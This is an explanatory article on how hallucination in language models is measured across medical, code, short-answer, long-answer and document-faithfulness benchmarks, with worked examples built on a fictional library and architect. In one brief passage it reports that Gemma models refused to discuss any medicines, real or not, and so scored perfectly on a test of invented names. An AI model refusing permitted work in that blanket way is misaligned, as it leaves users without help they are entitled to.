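Sotorasib, a drug for lung cancers with the KRAS G12C mutation, can illustrate all three errors in medicine. A model invents a drug if it recommends a nonexistent successor to sotorasib, and it misdescribes a real one if it gives sotorasib's target as KRAS G12D. It makes an unsuitable recommendation if it describes sotorasib correctly but recommends it for a patient whose tumour lacks the mutation. A reader could not detect this last error from the recommendation alone.

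One way to test medical models is to plant a false detail and see whether the model accepts it. For a 2025 article in *Communications Medicine*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short descriptions of patients, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. Physicians checked the descriptions, and six models then responded to them. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail instead of questioning it.

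The rates ranged from 50% to 82% across models and settings. A prompt that warned the models about possible inaccuracies lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most likely word each time, made no significant difference. This fits the distinction between the two senses of confabulation, since answers at temperature 0 hardly vary, so few of them are arbitrary, but they can still be false.

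These prompts, like the request for dotenv-vault-lite, were designed to induce hallucinations, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, where patient records seldom mention nonexistent diseases. Asgari and colleagues, also writing in 2025, in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested a more ordinary task. They had language models write clinical notes from consultation transcripts, and clinicians compared the notes with the transcripts sentence by sentence. Of 12,999 sentences, 1.47% contained a hallucination.

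The clinicians also graded each error as major if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. They rated 44% of the hallucinations as major. NIST similarly warns that a false summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

The two studies' rates aren't comparable, because one counted sentences and the other whole responses, and only Omar and colleagues planted errors. Unlike the legal and scholarly counts, the severity scale distinguishes errors by how much they matter. Getting the colour of a patient's coat wrong and omitting "not" before "allergic to penicillin" each count as one hallucination, but only the second is likely to harm anyone.

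### Code

Code is easier to check than legal or medical advice because a tester can run it. Many false statements in code cause an error message as soon as the computer reaches them.

Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Delulu*, built a benchmark on this principle. It covers fill-in-the-middle tasks, in which a model sees the code before and after a gap and writes the missing piece, as many code-completion tools do. They define four types of hallucination, each with its own error message in Python:

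- A method hallucination calls a function that an object doesn't have (AttributeError).
- A parameter hallucination passes a setting that a function doesn't accept (TypeError).
- An undefined-variable hallucination uses a name that nothing in the surrounding program has defined (NameError).
- An import hallucination loads a module that doesn't exist (ImportError).

To build the set, they took real code from public repositories and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a false version of each correct completion. The false version had to differ in exactly one element and follow the surrounding code's naming conventions. They favoured examples that misled other language models. They then ran both versions and kept a pair only if the original worked and the altered one produced the expected error. Three experts reviewed the remaining 1,957 pairs, edited 207 and rejected six, leaving 1,951 pairs in seven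 programming languages.

*CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2024) classifies errors more broadly. It runs models' solutions to programming problems and sorts the failures into four categories. Mapping hallucinations confuse the type or structure of data. Naming hallucinations refer to variables, attributes or modules that don't exist. Resource hallucinations need more memory or computation than is available. Logic hallucinations are code that runs but gives the wrong result, or text that isn't meaningful code.

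The table shows one line of Python for each main type. In the examples, `df` is a table of data from pandas, a real package, and `scores` is a list of three numbers.

| What is wrong | Example | Type in *Delulu* | Category in *CodeHalu* | Package-name test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The package doesn't exist | `import ostermoor_catalog` | Import | Naming | Fails |
| The package exists but lacks this module | `from sklearn.neural import DeepClassifier` | Import | Naming | Passes |
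| The method doesn't exist | `df.remove_nulls()` | Method | Naming | Passes |
| The parameter doesn't exist | `pd.read_csv("books.csv", skip_blank=True)` | Parameter | No separate category | Passes |
| Nothing has defined the variable | `print(row_count)` | Undefined variable | Naming | No package to check |
| The data types don't match | `total = "5" + 3` | Not covered | Mapping | No package to check |
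| The list is too large for memory | `grid = [0] * 10**12` | Not covered | Resource | No package to check |
| The sum is right but the divisor is wrong | `average = sum(scores) / 2` | Not covered | Logic | No package to check |

Only the first line fails a package-name test. The second produces the same kind of error but passes because `sklearn` is the import name of scikit-learn, which is on PyPI. A model could therefore have a package hallucination rate of zero and still write code that fails in seven of these eight ways.

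The three-way division also applies to most of these lines. `ostermoor_catalog` is an invented package, while `remove_nulls` and `skip_blank` misdescribe a real one, where the method is `dropna` and the parameter is `skip_blank_lines`. The undefined variable `row_count` doesn't fit the division because it refers to nothing outside the program. It is closer to a faithfulness error, since the line is inconsistent with the code around it.

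An unsuitable package, such as an abandoned one, may cause no error message, so it is hard to measure in tests of package names. Erfanian and colleagues exclude outdated functions, faulty logic and code that does the wrong job, because identifying these requires project-specific tests or human judgement. They say their benchmark gives a lower bound on how common hallucinations are.

Of the 11 open models tested, the best filled 84.5% of the gaps with working code. The other 15.5% can't all be counted as hallucinations, because a completion can fail for many other reasons, including mistakes in logic. Across the model families, only 0.7–2.0% of completions resembled the planted hallucination.

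Erfanian and colleagues also tested whether language models can spot the false versions. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of eight judges, accepted the correct version and rejected the false one in 92.1% of all pairs, but in only 83.4% of import pairs. Imports were also the hardest type for all four judges in an earlier round, before anyone had run the code to confirm the labels. Nothing in a plausible module name shows that it is false. A tester can look up a package name in the registry, but has to check the package itself for a module such as `sklearn.neural`.

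### Hallucinations and ordinary errors

Whether `average = sum(scores) / 2` is a hallucination or an error depends on how a tester defines the terms. Most benchmarks don't explicitly distinguish the two, but Alansari and Luqman define a hallucination as an unsupported real-world fact that the model generates, and an error as any other incorrect output. Confidence also matters, since a wrong answer is a hallucination if the model presents it as fact but an error if the model expresses doubt.

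Their annotators labelled the answers of 17 models to 827 Arabic questions, under these rules:

- An answer that contradicts verified sources is a factual hallucination.
- An answer that misinterprets the question is a faithfulness hallucination.
- A made-up fact in reply to an ambiguous or unanswerable question is a factual hallucination.
- An answer with a phrase such as "many people believe" is a factual hallucination.
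- "I don't know" and "this question cannot be answered" are not hallucinations.
- A cautious answer is not a hallucination.
- A clumsy answer that contains the correct information is not a hallucination.
- An answer that is right on the main point but wrong on a detail is not a hallucination, but the annotator marks the false part.

Under the last rule, the model that gave the right year and architect for the Ostermoor library but credited the architect with the wrong town hall would not count as having hallucinated. Its answer would be counted only as a partial hallucination, in a separate tally.

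GPT-5 had the lowest rate of factual hallucination, at 25%, and the highest rate was 85%. These rates are high partly because Alansari and Luqman selected 327 of their original questions on which at least three models had hallucinated, and wrote 500 more to exploit the same weaknesses.

In one borderline case, a model writes, "I'm not certain, but you could try `pip install ostermoor-catalog`." The package doesn't exist, but the answer is cautious, so under the rules it is an error, not a hallucination. A package-name test would count it as a hallucination because the judge looks only at the name. Both verdicts have some merit. The warning gives a programmer a reason to check before installing, but the command is just as dangerous if the programmer ignores the warning or a coding agent runs it automatically. A tester could count the name and separately record whether the model expressed doubt.

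The rules also make it unclear what counts as cautious. "I think cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis" would presumably pass. "Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" would fail, even though many people do believe it. Alansari and Luqman probably wanted to stop models from passing off a myth as general opinion, but annotators have to judge a sentence by its wording, not by whether it is true.

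The second case is an arithmetic question, which asks how far apart two people will be after two hours if they run at 4 and 3 kilometres an hour. The answer is 2 kilometres. Suppose a model confidently answers 1. By the general definition this looks like an ordinary error, since the model has miscalculated and hasn't made up a fact about the world. But the answer contradicts what anyone can verify, so an annotator who follows the first rule would label it a factual hallucination. Alansari and Luqman evidently intend the second reading, because their set includes 37 calculation questions and they report factual hallucinations for them. The faulty average in the table raises the same problem for code, since *CodeHalu* counts it as a hallucination and *Delulu* leaves it out.

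## Checking what a model states from memory

A chatbot with no document or search engine to consult has to answer from what it learned in training. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, because a language model stores it in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Testers check it in two main ways. They ask questions with short answers and compare each response with a key, or they ask for a longer text, split it into claims and look up each one. In a third kind of test, they ask about things that don't exist, so any description the model gives is wrong.

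### Questions with one answer

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA. Hired writers made up the questions, and each question had to have only one right answer. Writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. They had to ask for the city or the company. The answer also had to stay the same over time. A question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season, and writers could not add "as of 2023" instead.

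Each writer supplied a web page that supported the answer. A second person then answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites.

SimpleQA also excludes questions that four OpenAI models all answered correctly, so its scores don't show how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly in 2024, but few of them are as easy as naming the capital of France.

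To estimate how many answer keys were faulty, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The judging model marked 56 of these answers wrong. In 15 cases the model's marking was wrong, and in 13 the person had misread a source or answered incompletely. The other 28 revealed faults in the questions, so about 3% of SimpleQA is probably faulty. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one about the distance between two cities that didn't specify whether by road or by air. Others had two right answers, or reputable sources that disagreed.

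FACTS Parametric, a later set described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), starts from questions that interest many users and keeps those that are hard for models. Every answer must appear in Wikipedia, so it was probably in the models' training data.

Bang and colleagues have a language model write the 5,000 questions of PreciseWikiQA from Wikipedia pages. They sort the pages into ten bands and draw 500 from each. The bands are based on how central a page is in Wikipedia's network of links, which serves as a rough measure of how often its subject appears in training data. When they checked a sample of the answer keys, 97.2% were correct, close to the figure for SimpleQA's human writers.

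### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

In SimpleQA, a language model reads the question, the answer key and the response, then assigns one of three grades. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the answer key is Wout Weghorst.

| Response | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weghorst, with the minutes of his goals | Correct | It contains the key and doesn't contradict it |
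| Virgil van Dijk | Incorrect | It contradicts the key |
| Weghorst and perhaps van Dijk, but the model isn't sure | Incorrect | A hedged contradiction still counts |
| Advice to look it up online | Not attempted | It neither contains nor contradicts the key |

Whether the third response counts as a hallucination depends on the rules. Alansari and Luqman's annotators excused cautious answers, so they would probably not have counted it as one.

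Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the judge on two. The main reason to restrict a test to short answers is that they are easy to grade.

### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 in *SimpleQA Verified*. They work at Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on both versions.

The original was repetitive. It had 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model that was bad at this one subject could lose almost three percentage points. Haas and colleagues removed 1,231 questions that shared a source page with another question, and 431 more that were too similar in wording or meaning. They also rebalanced the answers, since a third of them were dates. (Another 809 questions went for a reason unrelated to their quality, because the publishers of the source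 pages had restricted how AI companies could use them.)

They then compared the keys with the original sources and with the answers of models that could search the web. They removed 101 questions with ambiguous wording or conflicting sources, and 44 whose numerical answers differed by more than 5% between sources. They also corrected keys that were more or less precise than the question required, such as a full date where the question asked only for a month and year.

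For about half of the remaining numerical questions, they replaced the single correct number with a range. For example, one question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The correct answer is 8,282, but the new rules accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365, so an answer of 8,333 is no longer marked wrong. Small counts still need an exact match. Accepting ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score from 56.5% to 58.4%, with no other changes.

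Finally, they discarded questions that all the leading models answered correctly. This made the set harder again, and average scores were about the same as on the original. GPT-4o and two Claude models scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower, possibly because Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model got wrong. Filtering this way can lower the scores of the models used to choose the questions, and of closely related models.

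In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55% of the 1,000 questions correctly from memory. Models that could search the web answered nearly all of them correctly, so the test is informative only with search turned off.

### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, replaced the human writers with a program built on GPT-5. The 6,000 questions in their test, *AA-Omniscience*, cover 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Together, these fields account for 44% of US wages.

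The program takes facts from authoritative and preferably recent documents, writes questions about them, and then revises or removes the bad ones. For example, it wrote a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Because many cases have, it narrowed the question to the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer is not a fact about Python itself. To make sure the questions are difficult, it also tries them on models from several companies.

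This makes the set much easier to extend and update than one written by hand. But Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's phrasing may suit OpenAI's own models. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the US and UK.

The tested model receives no documents or tools and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The judge can also grade an answer as partially correct. If the reference answer for the heating value of a type of coal is 24.8, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough.

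When the test launched in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. On the score that deducts points for wrong answers, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

Models have since improved a lot. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis released in October 2026. The gain is probably larger than the difference between these two figures, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the net score, which deducts points for wrong answers.

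Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the test as one of nine behind the company's overall ranking of models, so developers have a reason to want high scores. To keep the answers out of training data, Jackson and colleagues published only 10% of the original questions. If models had memorised the public questions, they would do better on those than on the private ones. Across 86 models, scores on version 1.1 averaged just 0.2 points higher on the private questions. The scores may be close partly because, for the first version, the company chose public questions that gave similar scores to the full set.

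### Knowing a fact and using it

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote a paragraph that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to choose the other. They also asked the model about the relevant facts separately. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight combinations of model and settings, and many errors occurred even though the model answered the separate questions correctly.

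In one of their examples, a model must choose whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi fits a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. The model may still answer "Einstein" because its training data so often mention him alongside relativity. A short-answer test therefore measures whether a model can produce a fact in response to a particular question, not whether it knows the fact in general.

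Whether a model states a fact correctly can also depend on the length of the answer. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions separately and as parts of longer requests. The answers often didn't match. A model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that but get it wrong in an account of his life. An answer was also more likely to be right if the ones before it were right, and wrong if they were wrong. Testers therefore have to check a model's long answers directly to find out how reliable they are.

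### Splitting a long answer into claims

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single grade for the whole text is not very informative. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits biographies into short factual statements and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, from 2024, checks statements with web searches instead of Wikipedia and adds a measure that penalises short answers. VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced the same year, checks only verifiable claims and so leaves out opinions.

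LongWiki, the long-answer task in HalluLens, combines these ideas. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a section of a Wikipedia page and writes a request that needs at least a paragraph in reply, such as a request to describe the effects of a particular cyclone on the island of Réunion. There are 250 requests.
2. The model under test responds without access to any documents, and a judging model sets aside refusals.
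3. Another model splits each remaining response into claims that can be checked.
4. A program collects the page behind the request and other Wikipedia pages whose titles contain names from it. It cuts them into passages and picks the five most similar to each claim.
5. A language model decides whether these passages support the claim.

Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia instead of a search engine because they are testing consistency with the training data. A web search is better for a test of factuality, since it can find recent facts and subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

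The third step can lose information. Bang and colleagues give an example in which a sentence about the Japanese Empress's flag describes its chrysanthemum as smaller than the one on another flag. Their list of claims covers the chrysanthemum, the white background and the square shape, but not the size, so the test would miss an error in the size.

### A four-sentence biography

Suppose a tester asks a model for a biography of Clara Voss, the architect of the Ostermoor library, and receives this:

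"Clara Voss was an architect, born in Ostermoor in 1874. She designed the town's public library, which opened in 1911, and its town hall. She was among the finest architects of her generation. She died in Hamburg in 1938."

The reference is an encyclopedia article. It gives 1876 as her year of birth, credits the town hall to somebody else, and doesn't mention where she died.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
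| Voss was an architect | Supported |
| She was born in Ostermoor | Supported |
| She was born in 1874 | Contradicted |
| She designed the public library | Supported |
| The library opened in 1911 | Supported |
| She designed the town hall | Contradicted |
| She was among the finest architects of her generation | Left out as an opinion |
| She died in Hamburg | Not found |
| She died in 1938 | Supported |

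Precision is the share of checkable claims that the reference supports:

precision = supported claims ÷ checkable claims = 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5%

Precision depends on two choices by the tester. Leaving out claims that the reference doesn't cover raises it to 5 ÷ 7, or 71%. Counting the opinion as an unsupported claim lowers it to 5 ÷ 9, or 56%. Voss may well have died in Hamburg, in which case the first figure is too low.

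A more cautious model could avoid both errors by being vague: "Clara Voss was an architect from Ostermoor, active in the early twentieth century. She designed the town's public library. She died in the 1930s." The article supports all five claims, so precision is 100%, but the reader learns less. A model that wrote only "Clara Voss was an architect" would also score 100%.

To discourage short answers, LongWiki adopts SAFE's second measure, recall at 32. This is the number of supported claims divided by 32, up to a maximum of 100%. F1 at 32 combines the two measures:

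F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Version | Supported claims | Precision | Recall at 32 | F1 at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 of 8 | 62.5% | 15.6% | 25.0% |
| Vague | 5 of 5 | 100% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| One sentence | 1 of 1 | 100% | 3.1% | 6.1% |

Recall penalises the single sentence heavily but has no effect on vagueness, because "in the 1930s" counts for as much as "in 1938". The vague biography therefore still beats the original. (All the F1 scores are low because the target of 32 claims is meant for answers of several paragraphs.)

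Bang and colleagues' results for models from 2024 show the same trade-off. Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than the larger Claude 3 Sonnet (65% against 57%) but lower recall (59% against 65%). Their F1 scores were almost identical, at about 58.5%, although the precision figures alone would suggest that Haiku was clearly better.

### Questions about things that don't exist

In NonExistentRefusal, the HalluLens task about invented subjects, a program creates 8,000 names by swapping words between the names of real animals, plants, bacteria or medicines and checking that the results aren't in a database of real names. For example, "Penapis lusitanica" looks like the scientific name of an animal, but no animal has that name. Another 1,950 names are for businesses, events and products that language models invented and for which a web search found nothing. Models often identify their own inventions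 as false, so two models propose names and a third combines them.

The score is the share of responses that treat the invented thing as real. The table gives this score for four of the 13 models, along with the share of PreciseWikiQA questions that each model declined to answer.

| Model | Accepted mixed names | Accepted names invented by models | Declined answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
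| Llama-3.1-405B | 11% | 2% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 7% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 78% | 8% |

These models are old, so the table is more useful for understanding the test than for choosing a model. The last column helps show whether a model recognised invented names or was only being cautious. Llama-3.1-8B accepted few invented names, but it also declined 83% of questions about real things. Google's Gemma models refused to discuss any medicines, real or invented, so they got perfect marks on that part without recognising any false names. A tester can detect this by including questions about real things of the same kind.

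The tester supplies the false name in NonExistentRefusal and in induced package prompts. A natural package prompt, such as a request for a script that searches the Ostermoor library's catalogue, contains no false name, so any false name in the answer must come from the model.

When a prompt asks about an invented subject, the tester knows the right response in advance and only has to judge whether the model gave it. A natural prompt for a script has many acceptable answers, so the tester has to extract the package names from the model's answer and look them up. Declining is the right response to a request to describe the invented "Penapis lusitanica", but a model that declines to write a script usually fails to help, even though it avoids inventing a package.

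A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. It might reject unfamiliar names that a user supplies but still invent plausible ones when it needs a package for an unusual job. Models often recognise names they have invented, which suggests that a model might even reject a package name it had just made up, if someone asked about it. But Bang and colleagues told their models to make names up, which is different from inventing one by accident while writing a program.

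### Finding faults in the test

As models improve, faults in a test account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have faulty answer keys that mark right answers wrong. Those keys explain at most 5% of the failures of a model that fails 600 questions, but they could explain half the failures of a model that fails 60.

An outdated answer key was right when it was written but no longer is. Jackson and colleagues prefer recent sources, which makes their questions more useful but perhaps also quicker to go out of date, since laws and software documentation keep changing. Typically, a key is outdated when newer models all give the same "wrong" answer to a question that older models passed. A tester can also give the questions to a model with web search. Such models answered nearly all of SimpleQA Verified correctly, so a question they fail is worth rechecking.

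Ambiguous questions tend to divide good answerers between two defensible answers, such as the distance by road and the distance by air. Test writers can often find these questions by asking several well-informed people or models, and can then reword or drop them.

Gaps in the reference are harder to notice because a true claim that is missing from it looks like a hallucination. In a long-answer test, the tester can record "contradicted" and "not found" separately and read a sample of the "not found" claims. If these are much more common for obscure subjects, the reference may be at fault, though models also invent more about them. LongWiki partly avoids this problem by using only the better-known half of its Wikipedia pages, so its results don't apply to obscure subjects. In a test that uses invented subjects, a small café that the tester believes is invented may exist without appearing in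 any search result, and the test would count a correct description of it as a hallucination.

The judging model makes mistakes too, sometimes because its instructions are inconsistent. Under Jackson and colleagues' instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the key is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the key is 28.

Haas and colleagues looked for such problems by having SimpleQA's judge grade each response ten times, at a high temperature so that its grades would vary. They read the responses whose grades differed most. Many were right but contained extra information, or gave a number that was nearly right. Others neither answered nor clearly declined. For example, one question asks how long a character in the television series *Severance* worked in his department, and a model replied that the series never gives the exact number of years. The reference answer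 is seven, and the judge's grades varied on whether the reply counted as an attempt to answer.

Under the rewritten instructions, the judge grades only the direct answer and ignores any extra information. A response that lists several candidates must settle on one, or it counts as not attempted. Without this rule, a model could list every plausible answer and be marked correct if the judge noticed the right one.

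Repeated grading finds only the cases where the judge is inconsistent. If the judge makes the same mistake ten times, the grades agree, so a person still has to read a random sample of the responses, including those with identical grades.

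## Checking statements against a supplied document

Language models often work from a document in the prompt instead of from memory. An analyst might paste in a company's annual report and ask for a summary, or a shop's chatbot might fetch the returns policy before it answers a customer. Testers check whether the document supports what the model writes. This measures faithfulness to the document, so even a true statement can count as a hallucination if the document doesn't support it.

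The rule is strict because people who read a summary usually assume that all of it comes from the source. If the model adds statements from memory, readers can't tell which ones they are, and some will be wrong or out of date.

### A notice and its summary

Suppose a tester gives a model this notice to summarise:

"The Ostermoor public library will close for repairs on 3 March and reopen on 14 April. Readers can return books at the town hall during the repairs. The library will not charge fines until it reopens."

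The model writes:

"The Ostermoor library, which opened in 1911, will close for repairs on 3 March and reopen on 4 April. Readers can return books at the town hall."

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The library opened in 1911 | True, but unsupported |
| It will close for repairs on 3 March | Supported |
| It will reopen on 4 April | Contradicted |
| Readers can return books at the town hall | Supported |

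Belikova and Rykov classify a statement as supported, contradicted or undetermined relative to the available evidence. The opening year is undetermined because the notice gives no evidence about it. A test with only two labels would count both the year and the reopening date as hallucinations. An annotator using RAGTruth's labels would mark "4 April" as a conflict with the document and "which opened in 1911" as a baseless addition.

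The summary also leaves out the suspension of fines. This is not a hallucination, since faithfulness concerns only what the summary contains.

A claim that the library would be closed for six weeks would be harder to judge. The notice doesn't state the length of the closure, but its start and end dates are exactly six weeks apart. Most people would probably accept the claim, though a judge that looks for explicit statements might not.

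### From documents to verdicts

The tester first chooses the documents. Models may have seen documents from the web during training, but Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that these are still usable, because the requests about them are new and the test measures whether a model keeps to the document, which pretraining doesn't teach.

The model may have to summarise the document, answer a question about it, or answer from passages that a search program has retrieved. With retrieved passages, a faithfulness test checks only how the model used them. If the program retrieved last year's notice about the Ostermoor library, a model that repeated last year's dates would pass.

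The judge then labels the whole response, each sentence, each claim or the exact words that are unsupported. Labeling whole responses makes longer ones look worse. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with 10 claims has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a summary with 30 claims has a 26% chance.

A trained classifier can check a statement by scoring how well the document supports it. Many of these classifiers are based on work in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. That task is slightly different, and Qi and colleagues report that ready-made inference models did poorly when an early study used them to check news summaries.

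Jacovi and colleagues use a judging model instead of specialised classifiers because those classifiers either handle only short texts or can't do the reasoning that some verdicts need.

### Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

Since 2023, Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, has ranked models by how faithfully they summarise articles. Each model receives the same articles, with instructions to use only the information given, infer nothing, and keep the summary to at most 20% of the article's length. A model that described the library's closure as six weeks long would arguably break the rule against inference.

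HHEM, the company's own classifier, scores each summary from 0 to 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is their share of all summaries.

A model may also reply that it can't summarise the text. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports a separate answer rate, because a model could otherwise improve its ranking by refusing the hardest articles. Vectara's list of the 25 best models includes only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles.

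Until late 2025 the test had 1,000 articles, and the leading models' rates on them had become too close to tell the models apart. Vectara replaced the set with 7,731 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport. The longest have about 32,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Roughly half are complex; one, for example, is an extract from a technical manual on how a processor starts up.

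Rates on the new set were much higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, reached 13.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

The rates rose because the test became harder, not because the models became less faithful. Models hallucinated more on long articles than on short ones, and more on complex articles than on simple ones. Length may matter partly because the 20% limit allows longer summaries of longer articles, with more claims that could be wrong. Vectara changed the prompt at the same time, so the new articles may not account for the whole increase. Rates from the old and new sets aren't comparable, even for the same model.

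Several of the models above 10% are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They may draw more inferences, which the prompt forbids, or write longer summaries. The rates alone can't show which explanation is right. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, which would help check the second.

Outsiders can't easily check the verdicts because the articles are private and the leaderboard uses the commercial version of HHEM. Vectara has released an open version of HHEM-2.1, but running it on other articles is a different test. Vectara sells HHEM, so it has a commercial interest in the test's reputation.

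### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, from Google, covers more kinds of request. It has 1,719 prompts, half of them public, and each pairs a web document with a human-written request about it. In one, the document is about robots that clean skyscraper windows, and the request is to explain how they work and what they mean for people who do the job now. The documents average 2,500 tokens, and the longest have 32,000. The writers avoided requests that needed creative writing, specialist knowledge or mathematics, so that most failures would come from unfaithfulness to the document rather than the difficulty of the task.

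A response counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. A model could therefore do well by writing very little. If a user asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the model could answer that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The annual report would support that answer, but the user would learn nothing from it.

To prevent this, the judging models also check whether each response adequately addresses the request. A response that doesn't counts as inaccurate, even if it is faithful to the document. Evasive responses therefore lower a model's score on FACTS Grounding, whereas Vectara's leaderboard excludes refusals from its hallucination rate.

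Language models tend to favour their own output when judging, so Jacovi and colleagues used three judges from different companies: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each judge labels every response, and the benchmark averages the percentages they accept rather than taking a vote on each response. If the judges accepted 80%, 70% and 60% of a model's responses, the model would score 70% before any deduction for evasive responses.

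The second version, which *The FACTS Leaderboard* describes, keeps the prompts but has two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. These were some of the scores in December 2025:

| Model | FACTS Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
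| o4-mini | 29.3% |

The top four models all come from the two companies that made the judges, and two of the four are the judges themselves. Favouritism may have helped these models, since the differences at the top are small. It can't explain most of the ranking, though, because OpenAI also made o3 and o4-mini, which had the lowest scores of the 15 models tested.

Gemini 3 Pro failed on 31% of these prompts but on only 13.6% of Vectara's articles. The two tests use different documents, tasks and judges, and only the 31% figure includes evasive responses, so the gap doesn't show that either figure is wrong.

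### How often judges agree with people

Before choosing their judges, Jacovi and colleagues compared the candidates' verdicts with people's labels on about 400 responses, and the comparison for the second version used 320. The table shows both kinds of error for each judge with the prompt chosen for it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, the error rates follow from their published precision and recall. Balanced accuracy averages the share of unfaithful responses that a judge rejects and the share of faithful ones that it accepts, so random guessing would score 50%.

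| Judge | Version | Unfaithful responses accepted | Faithful responses rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First | 56% | 5% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First | 45% | 11% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | First | 32% | 17% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Second | 51% | 17% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | Second | 32% | 27% | 70% |

The newer judges aren't necessarily worse, because they judged different responses. On the second set of responses, the three older judges, using their original prompts, did worse than the two newer ones. Newer models' errors may be harder to spot. If so, a judge's accuracy needs measuring again whenever the models under test change.

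If the judges rejected faithful responses as often as in the table, a model that was always faithful would score only about 78%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% would be close to the maximum. By the same reasoning, a model that was never faithful would score about 42%, yet o3 and o4-mini scored less. Either they gave many evasive responses or the judges caught more of their errors than the table suggests, so the 78% is only a rough guide.

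The wording of a judge's instructions also affects its verdicts. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts for each judge. With one adapted from SimpleQA, GPT-4o accepted 98% of the unfaithful responses. With another that included a double-check, it accepted only 18% of them but rejected 39% of the faithful ones. The SimpleQA prompt still had higher accuracy, at 84% against 64%, because most of the responses were faithful, so a judge that accepted almost everything was usually right. The researchers chose prompts by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful responses, weighting both groups equally.

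FaithBench is a harder test of hallucination detectors. Qi and colleagues describe it as a set of challenging summaries from ten language models in eight families, chosen with the help of leading detectors. The best detector reached a balanced accuracy of only about 60%. The set leaves out easy cases, so that figure doesn't apply to ordinary summaries, but the hard cases matter most when comparing two good models.

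FaithBench also has labels for "questionable" and "benign" cases, because people don't always agree on what counts as a hallucination. Annotators might well differ over the six-week closure, or call the library's opening year benign, and no judge can match all of them when they disagree.

A judging model agrees with people noticeably more often when it is shown how people labelled other models' summaries of the same article. This method works only for articles that people have already labelled.

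### A true rate of 3% and a false-alarm rate of 5%

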